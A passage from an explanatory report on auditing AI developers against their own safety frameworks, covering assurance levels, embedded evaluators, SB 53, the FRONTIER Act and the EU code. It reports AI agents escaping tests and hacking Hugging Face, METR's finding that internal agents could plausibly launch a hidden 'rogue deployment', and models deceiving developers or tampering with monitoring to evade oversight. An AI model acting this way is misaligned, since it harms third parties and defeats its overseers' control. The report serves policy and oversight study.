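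Employers have posted more audits since then. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 found in public up to November 2024. That number has the same limitation, because nobody knows how many audits employers should have posted.

### Who checked the checkers in New York?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In testimony on a city council bill, the department said it had not received a significant number of complaints and described its approach as "education-first". The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied, because an applicant rejected by a program may never learn that the employer used one.

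Complaints could also get lost. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question.

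The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Their review was a repeat check like those in Gujarat, but of the regulator rather than the auditor, and the results differed just as widely. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It had chosen the 32 from lists of companies that had published an audit, so an employer that published nothing was less likely to be examined than one that tried to comply.

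The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits to employers, it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows it.

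Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner and a larger budget, and that automated decision-making was among the commissioner's early priorities.

### Conditions for an audit that changes conduct

These cases differ in who controlled the check and what happened afterwards.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Boeing 737 MAX | New York's Local Law 144 |
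|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selected the checker? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Boeing | The employer |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central fund | Boeing | The employer |
| Who rechecked? | Hardly anyone | Independent colleges | The FAA, with incomplete information | The city, rarely and not thoroughly |
| Where did the results go? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The FAA, with important omissions | The employer's website, if it posted them |
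| What followed a bad finding? | Little, since the regulator distrusted the reports | Probable penalties for extreme polluters | Warnings and a promised correction after the first crash | Nothing under this law, once published |

The evidence is strongest for changing how auditors are selected, paid and rechecked all at once, because a randomised trial in Gujarat tested these changes together and the same audit firms behaved differently when the terms changed. The evidence for each change separately is weaker. The supply-chain study supports having someone other than the audited firm pay the auditor. Gujarat's old system shows that making audited firms change auditors every three years is not enough if they can choose the next one.

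Whoever rechecks an audit needs access to the original evidence and should have nothing to gain from agreeing with the auditor. Rechecks also work better unannounced. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of audit visits in advance, so a manager could run the pollution-control equipment for the day, much as Volkswagen's software turned on the emissions controls for an official test.

Publishing audit results in New York did less than its supporters had hoped. Employers could keep bad results private, and applicants had trouble finding the good results that were published. In Gujarat, the improvement came from giving more accurate reports to a regulator with power over the plants. Publication may still help outsiders notice missing reports, but only if they have a list of everyone required to publish one.

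Whether an organisation changes after a bad audit depends on the consequences it faces. In Gujarat, plants cut their pollution where the regulator was likely to impose a serious penalty, but many others stayed over the limit even though their auditors now reported it. Honest audits with no consequences would probably have recorded the pollution more accurately but not reduced it.

The New York case adds the condition that someone other than the organisation must decide whether the rule applies. Gujarat's designers could mostly take this for granted, because a plant's products and wastewater volume largely settled whether it needed an audit, and an official could check both. In New York, the answer depends on how much an employer's managers trust a piece of software. The employer's account of that is much harder to check, so it may never be audited, however carefully auditors are chosen.

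## What could an auditor of an AI developer check today?

Whether an AI developer followed its safety framework depends mostly on what its staff did before a release. The evidence is inside the company, in reports, computer logs and people's memories, whereas auditors in Gujarat could measure what came out of a chimney. In 2026 a few outsiders saw more of this internal evidence than before, but they were usually assessing how dangerous the models were, not whether the company had kept its rules.

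### Testing, reviewing and auditing

An audit can mean several kinds of outside work. A tester gives a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and reports what it can do. A reviewer reads the developer's risk report and looks for weak evidence or gaps in its argument. A compliance auditor compares what the company promised with what its staff did. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if everyone followed it.

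In the hospital, a tester would assess the surgeon's skill, and a reviewer would read the hospital's report to its board. A compliance auditor would check whether the team had read the checklist aloud. Someone assessing whether the procedure was adequate might discover that the booking office was copying the wrong side of the body into the consent forms.

The outside tests of GPT-5.3-Codex could not show whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for that model, or whether staff had put them in place. OpenAI answered both questions itself, though they are questions for a compliance auditor.

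### Following one rule through a company

Suppose a framework requires a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks to be working before the developer releases any model rated High in cybersecurity. The rule is invented, but it resembles OpenAI's. An auditor who wanted to know whether staff followed it for one release would need several kinds of evidence:

| What the auditor needs to know | Evidence inside the company | What outsiders usually see |
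|---|---|---|
| Did the rule apply? | Full test results, and a record of who rated the model and when | The rating and selected scores |
| What counts as "working"? | Procedures that name the filter, its settings and the person responsible | The wording of the framework |
| Who approved the release, and what did they know? | The safeguards report, approval emails and minutes of meetings | A summary in the system card |
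| Was the filter on when customers got access? | System logs and records of settings | How the public model behaves later |
| Did it block attacks? | The auditor's own attacks on the version customers use | Results from testers the developer chose |
| Did staff work as the documents describe? | Interviews, and watching staff carry out the process | Accounts by people who have left |

Homewood and colleagues list many of these sources. They rate system logs and test results as highly confidential, and approval emails and staff interviews as moderately confidential. Outsiders therefore tend to see the company's description of a step but not the records that would confirm it.

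Dates are the most important thing to check. Suppose an approval email from Friday says the filter is live, but the logs show that the first customer used the model at nine on Monday morning and the filter did not check any requests until Wednesday afternoon. An auditor who received only the email would conclude that staff had followed the rule. An auditor with the logs would see that they hadn't, and might learn from interviews whether somebody lied or an engineer switched on the wrong version. The auditor would also have to ask when employees started using the model, because a rule about "release" may not cover weeks of internal deployment.

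Vague rules need an extra step. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that an auditor can mark as present or absent. They give the example of a developer that wants to keep its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. It could:

- name two employees to monitor the safety case;
- keep a procedure for the engineer on call to report incidents;
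- have product managers sort feedback from users;
- review possible threats every quarter;
- hold a meeting about the safety case after each release.

The reviewer would test a random selection of the controls. This makes a vague promise much easier to check, but staff can tick off a control without carrying it out, just as they can with a surgical checklist. For example, a company could name two monitors who never open the document, so the reviewer would have to ask them what they last changed in it and why.

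Employees may not answer an auditor frankly. Homewood and colleagues mention several reasons, including fear of retaliation, pay that depends on a successful launch, and confidentiality agreements. The company may also worry that a written finding could prove negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and anonymous ways to report concerns, and note that staff sometimes tell an auditor about problems they have kept from their managers.

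Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an auditor who reads about a security weakness can leak it or use it. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can reduce the risk by having auditors work in a supervised room and recording which files they open. The risk does not justify refusing to let any outsider see the records.

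### How much assurance would an audit give?

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI employee who regretted promoting iterative deployment, now works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The institute wants outside experts to examine whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions, as well as individual models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit would know how much it could have missed:

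| Level | Time and access | Could find | Would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months; one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; decision records, interviews and samples of logs | Careless work; departures from policy in the areas examined | Long-running concealment; problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
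| 3: high | Several years; all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

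Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon.

The choice between those levels determines whether an audit can detect evasion. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so a developer that completes the forms but neglects the procedure could pass. At level 2, they compare the forms with other evidence. Brundage and colleagues give a sample finding for each level. The level 1 auditor finds no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is a finding about the model. The level 2 auditor has "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which answers the question about the invented filter.

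In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-year, if companies invested in protecting confidential information and auditors agreed on common methods. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027, but were unsure. Some of the necessary tools barely exist. To rule out a hidden model, for example, an auditor has to account for how the company used its computing power, and the company's records may not be good enough.

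Several of the paper's authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which could be hired to do these audits. They know the practical obstacles better than most, but they also stand to gain if audits become common. Brundage and other co-authors also contributed to the paper on compliance reviews, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

Finding auditors with the right skills may be harder than paying them. Homewood and colleagues compared possible reviewers in 2025 and judged that the large accounting firms had experience of compliance work but knew little about advanced AI, while METR and Apollo knew AI but had never done a compliance review. The researchers suggested pairing the two kinds of organisation, which would fill the gap in skills but could leave it unclear who was responsible for a mistake.

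They also described a minimal review that a developer could choose. An accounting firm would look only at high-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes. The developer would announce that a review had taken place but publish no findings, and it wouldn't delay anything even if it had broken its own rules. Such a review would cost little and couldn't detect the filter that was switched on late, but the developer could still cite it as a reason for trust.

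### What outsiders saw in 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access any customer had. Those with more access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when they tested, what they examined and what they published. Their results also went out of date quickly, because companies changed their systems without inviting them back. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage as one of the first level 1 audits.

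METR got considerably more access in an exercise that began in February 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how employees used them and how the companies monitored them.

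According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing about it. METR describes its own assessment as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. The finding concerned models that no customer could use, and outsiders could hardly have reached it without the companies' help.

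The exercise was designed to assess risk, so it did not establish whether the four companies had followed their safety frameworks. It also relied on the companies to identify their most capable models. Even if METR studied a model in depth, it could not prove that the company had no stronger one. Ruling out a stronger model would require the records of computing power that Brundage and colleagues associate with the higher levels of assurance.

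METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which confidential information METR could publish. A developer has good reason to remove details that would help an attacker, but it could also remove embarrassing ones. Someone who reads only the public report can't tell how much of either is missing. METR also had no authority to make the companies act on its conclusions.

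In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer on a continuing basis, and OpenAI pledged to match it. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. An evaluator who is present when staff approve a release could see the evidence before anyone has tidied it up, and notice if staff skipped a step. But Short and colleagues found that factory auditors recorded fewer violations on return visits. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for a year could also start recording fewer violations, so someone else should occasionally recheck their work.

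The companies can also end or narrow the arrangement. A coalition of advocacy organisations, in a letter to Senate leaders, called such promises a step forward that would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked Congress to require independent audits and to have the government, not the companies, set the safety standards. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

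### Which audits will be compulsory?

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers at the end of 2026 was still voluntary.

| Arrangement | What it involves | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access for outsiders | Pledged in September 2026 | None |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit | Audits begin in 2028 | State law |
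| FRONTIER Act | A yearly compliance audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Introduced in July 2026; under revision | None unless Congress passes it |

President Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

The FRONTIER Act would go much further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on larger companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, which describes the bill as introduced, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need an annual independent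 audit. The auditor would check whether the company had complied with its own framework. The company would have to publish a redacted report and send it to the government.

A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by a Commerce Department official. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, including its use inside the company. Developers that broke these audit duties could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

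The bill therefore requires checks on both compliance and adequacy, at least for the largest developers. They could afford it, since a level 2 audit costing $1 million would be 0.01% of the $10 billion in spending that puts a company in the top category.

Groups that disagree about much else support audits. A senior OpenAI executive endorsed the bill's requirement for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. AVERI's head of US policy praised its "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Representative Sam Liccardo said large developers and safety advocates both supported third-party auditing.

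The main dispute is over state laws. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including auditing. Trahan's office named Illinois's SB 315 as one of its targets, so the state could have lost its audit requirement before the first audit was due. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary under which stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text.

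*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build other AI systems with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may help Trahan, but her supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if the current Congress doesn't pass it before then. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate on a 1 December panel both doubted that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year.

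### Can a company pass by promising little?

Gallagher objects that an auditor who checks a company against its own rules will pass a company that wrote easy ones, and she uses Anthropic as an example. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

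Gallagher is inferring Anthropic's motive. A company that can be fined for breaking its written promises has an ordinary reason to promise less, even if it intends to do more. But the incentive is a problem whatever Anthropic intended. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests and completes nine, while another promises two and completes both. The more careful company would fail a compliance audit and the other would pass. If such audits became compulsory with no minimum standard, developers might weaken their frameworks.

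An audit against weak rules can still find false claims and skipped steps, and it can show that the rules are weak. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments that are too vague to check, and sometimes report that they can't determine whether a company complied. An honest auditor might report this about OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But an auditor who hopes the company will hire it again has a reason to interpret the promise favourably.

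Gallagher proposes having someone else write the standards, as in American accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the rules that companies' accounts must follow, so a company can't choose an easier definition of profit just before its audit. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises the board.

But independent standards don't guarantee honest audits. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about audit firms that depend on a few large clients. Accountants also know far more about measuring profit than anyone knows about measuring the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy researcher who contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best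 standards. She agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but disagrees that the regulated companies should write them.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a related idea called a regulatory market. As Gallagher describes it, the government decides what outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies compete to find ways to achieve them. If the government wanted to prevent models from helping amateurs build biological weapons, one body might require certain filters and another might limit who could use the model. Each could change its methods faster than a legislature could change a law.

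Competition could also weaken regulation. If developers choose their regulator, the most lenient one may attract the most clients, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. To prevent this, the government would need to withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the required outcome. That is feasible for common harms, but much harder for catastrophes that have never happened.

In 2025 California legislators considered two bills on parts of this problem. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. The register would make it easier to identify and discipline auditors. The certifying bodies would also need a sound standard to apply.

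The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't comply with an empty document. The verifier of a very large developer would apply a broader test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company wouldn't write that standard, but two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite answers. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the December panel that legislators first had to define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

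A standards body could start by requiring developers to test a model before employees use it widely, keep dated logs of when each safeguard was running, and test again after a large gain in ability. An auditor could check all three without knowing exactly how dangerous the model was, so the hardest measurement problems wouldn't have to be solved first. These requirements would also have made several of the disputes over OpenAI, Google and xAI easier to settle.

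### How close are these plans to audits that have worked?

Present arrangements fall well short of the system that made auditors in Gujarat more accurate. Developers decide whether to invite an evaluator, and they can influence what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues would ban developers from paying their auditors at level 3 and above, but would still allow it at the two levels recommended for now. They also propose limits on shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that would audit the auditors. That body would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

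The FRONTIER Act would add serious consequences and give the verifier access to the original records. But the largest developers would still hire their own verifiers, even if the government licensed each one. The bill asks Congress's auditors to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. These reports might reveal a problem, but they would not correct any particular audit. Utah legislators are considering how to prevent the same conflict of interest in their state, according to Keith. Assigning verifiers at random from a licensed list, and paying them through a levy on developers, would be closer to what worked in Gujarat, though only a few organisations currently have the skills to be on such a list.

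The bill gives companies less discretion over whether its duties apply, because computing power, revenue and spending are easier to check than how much a New York manager trusts a piece of software. But within a framework, the developer still decides whether to rate a model High or Critical. An auditor who must accept that rating could confirm that staff followed every rule for a High model without asking whether the model should have been rated Critical.

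## Can law make a company's own safety rules binding?

An auditor who finds that an AI developer broke its own safety framework can only report the breach, unless the breach is also illegal. California made such breaches illegal at the start of 2026, and New York will do the same in January 2027. In both states, each company still writes the rules it has to follow. The European Union goes further by setting some of the rules itself.

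### How SB 53 works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. California became the first US state to regulate developers of the most advanced models directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the statute, such a company must:

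1. **Publish a safety framework.** It has to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages models in internal use.
2. **Follow the framework.**
3. **Report on each new model.** When it releases the model, the company must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under the framework.
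4. **Tell the state about certain serious incidents**, usually within 15 days.
5. **Make no materially false or misleading statement** about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it complies with its framework.

A company that fails in any of these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

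Under SB 53, the duty to follow the framework therefore applies when staff skip a step, and the ban on misleading statements applies if the company then claims the step was done. The statute excuses a misleading statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If a court decided that OpenAI had misread its own rule on GPT-5.3-Codex, an honest misreading might excuse the company's statements about its compliance, but not the missing safeguards.

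The law sets few requirements for what a framework must contain. A company must describe how it sets its thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes. A hospital under a similar law would have to publish and use a surgical checklist, but the checklist could omit checking the patient's name. A company can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so people could rely for up to a month on a rule the company has already dropped.

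SB 53 requires no outside audit, so the attorney general has to learn of a violation from the company's own documents, a watchdog, a journalist or an employee. The law protects staff who work on serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. These employees are well placed to notice a skipped step, but they won't think to report it if they have come to see the omission as normal, as the shuttle engineers did with damaged O-rings.

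### New York and the European Union

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who writes the safety framework? | The developer | The developer | The developer, within requirements set by the Act and the code |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
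| Who enforces it? | The attorney general | The attorney general, alongside a new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's legislature originally passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the lower amounts as part of a version closer to California's law.

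The EU's AI Act places duties directly on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or by other means.

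Companies that sign the code write their own frameworks, but the code names four risks they must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and they must send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. The company still makes that judgement, but the Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of the model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. A developer could still be breaking the Act even if it faithfully followed its own framework, if that framework had no real requirements.

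In a letter to California in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) said it intended to sign the EU code, which already created requirements similar to many that the state was considering. It asked California to avoid duplicating or contradicting such rules.

California and the EU differ far more in their fines than in the duties they impose. In the earlier cost model, skipping a test saved $30 million and had a 10 per cent chance of being detected. The largest fine for one violation would add $100,000 to the expected cost of skipping the test in California, compared with $60 million in the EU for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

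Gallagher also considers California's fine too small to deter anyone, and compares it with OpenAI's valuation, then $730 billion. But a company might commit several violations at once, and the publicity from a case could cost it more than the fine. The EU figure is a ceiling that the Commission may never approach. Even so, the California fine alone would rarely persuade an executive to delay a launch. It would matter more to a company whose lawyers insist on avoiding any violation. They can do that by making sure staff follow the framework or by making the framework easier to follow.

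### Why a legal framework may promise less

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two sets of safety rules, a voluntary policy and a framework written with regulation in mind.

| | Voluntary policy | Legal framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*: regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a duty to delay in two situations | *Frontier Compliance Framework*: levels of risk with no binding safeguards attached, according to Gallagher |
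| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*: High and Critical thresholds in three areas, with safeguards for each and a halt to development at Critical | *Frontier Governance Framework*: three levels of risk in four areas, with measures to reduce the risk at each level |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law and, according to Gallagher, suggested that the bill would make all companies spell out how they assess and reduce risks. But it wrote a separate framework to satisfy the law, and said this framework explained how it would reduce risks. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary statement of what it considered best practice, including where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

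Companies have a respectable reason to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from their legally binding framework. A company may hesitate to try an ambitious safeguard if it could be fined when the safeguard turns out to be impractical. If a binding framework had set the testing deadline that Anthropic admitted missing, the admission would have given the attorney general evidence of a violation.

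But the arrangement leaves Anthropic's most specific promises outside the duty to follow a published framework. SB 53 makes this easy because it requires a company to describe its "approach" to reducing risk, but not to promise a particular safeguard for a particular danger. Anthropic can therefore be right that its legal framework explains its approach, and Gallagher can be right that the framework binds the company to very little.

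The law can still apply to a voluntary policy, because the ban on misleading statements covers any statement a developer makes about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it appears. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have carried out an outside review that its voluntary policy required, the claim could be unlawful even though skipping the review was not. The company could avoid that liability by admitting that it had skipped the review, and under the four tests it would then have broken its policy without evading it.

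OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and told Fortune that the framework explained how the company's safety practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". The framework's four categories match the four risks in the EU code, which also calls for risk levels, so OpenAI probably intended one document to serve both jurisdictions.

The newer framework has categories for loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not use as rating categories. But it lacks the Preparedness Framework's category for AI that speeds up AI research. If SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow only the newer framework, the company could break a rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without violating that requirement.

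Dean Ball thinks AI changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards, which is also a defence of SB 53. He considers the law's lack of detailed instructions arguably a strength, according to Gallagher, and wants technologists to lead instead of technocrats. Anthropic's experience gives this view some support, since most of its quick tests of biological knowledge had become too easy for its models by early 2026. If a law had prescribed those tests in 2024, every developer would now have to run tests that provide almost no information, and legislators might take years to replace them.

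Ball's argument is stronger for technical methods than for duties that don't go out of date. A legislature can require a company to attach some safeguard to each level of risk, or to publish the level it assigned to a model, without choosing the test or the safeguard. SB 53 leaves even those choices to the company. Gallagher predicts that companies that write their own standards will end up with the weakest ones.

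The evidence for that prediction is still thin, since it comes largely from Anthropic, and OpenAI's legal framework added categories. Promising more had a different drawback for OpenAI, because the added categories gave a watchdog something specific to check.

### The missing risk levels

OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it will assess each new model in four categories and assign it a "risk tier" from one to three in each. In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not done this for any major model released since it published the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers. The cards also had no sections for the four categories.

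The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times during the year. Tyler Johnston, its founder, said it was "totally up to" companies to choose their rules, and that the law only required them to follow the ones they chose. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said it invests heavily in evaluating new risks and shares its findings in system cards and safety frameworks.

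OpenAI did rate these models under the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the top rating in cybersecurity. Someone who wanted to know how dangerous Astra was at hacking would learn more from that rating, and the tests behind it, than from a number between one and three. The two frameworks do not cover the same ground, however:

| Category in the legal framework | Does a Preparedness Framework rating fill the gap? |
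|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Largely |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Partly, because it rates biological and chemical risks |
| Harmful manipulation | No |
| Loss of control | No, according to the Midas Project |

The gap on loss of control is awkward for OpenAI because its agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face two months before Astra's release. A system card can include results from tests for deception and other behaviour related to loss of control without giving a tier, as the card for GPT-5.3-Codex did. But readers would then have to judge how serious the results were, which OpenAI promised in its framework to do itself.

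OpenAI's staff may have assigned tiers without publishing them. Signatories to the EU code send their model reports to the AI Office, and the public does not normally see the full versions, so OpenAI could have given each model four tiers in a confidential report. That would have satisfied the rule to assign tiers, but OpenAI might still have violated SB 53's separate requirement to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. SB 53 lets a company redact a document for reasons such as trade secrets or security, but the company must say what kind of information it removed and why.

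This dispute should be much easier to settle than most others between OpenAI and its critics, because nobody has to decide whether a safeguard "sufficiently minimizes" a risk. The attorney general could ask OpenAI for 12 tiers, four for each of the three releases, and the dates staff assigned them. If the tiers don't exist, OpenAI would need a convincing reason why its own framework did not require them. If they exist and predate each release, the remaining argument would be about what OpenAI had to publish.

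### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The breach was a hacking attack by OpenAI's own models, which seems like the kind of event a safety law should cover. OpenAI revealed its role voluntarily.

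The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain this. It covers loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. A serious attack that exposes another company's data may therefore not be reportable.

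The duty to follow a framework is separate from the duty to report an incident. If OpenAI's framework under SB 53 made a specific promise about containing models during tests, breaking that promise could violate the law even if nobody had to report the result. A vague promise would be much harder for the state to enforce.

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. Constantin described OpenAI as the first major AI developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models couldn't get round a company's internal controls.

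OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, but an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems would not, even if the agents gained control of the equipment used to monitor them. Such an attack might be a better warning of future danger than a small theft of data from another company.

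The request may reflect self-interest as well as concern. OpenAI was already tightening its monitoring after the breach, so a legal requirement would put a similar burden on its competitors. It could still improve safety, because a law that applied to every developer would weaken the argument about competition that Anthropic used when it dropped its pledge to pause. Constantin reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, which is a reason to apply such a rule to the whole industry.

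### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with state law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

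The caption of California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws and does not cite SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the same two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
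- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

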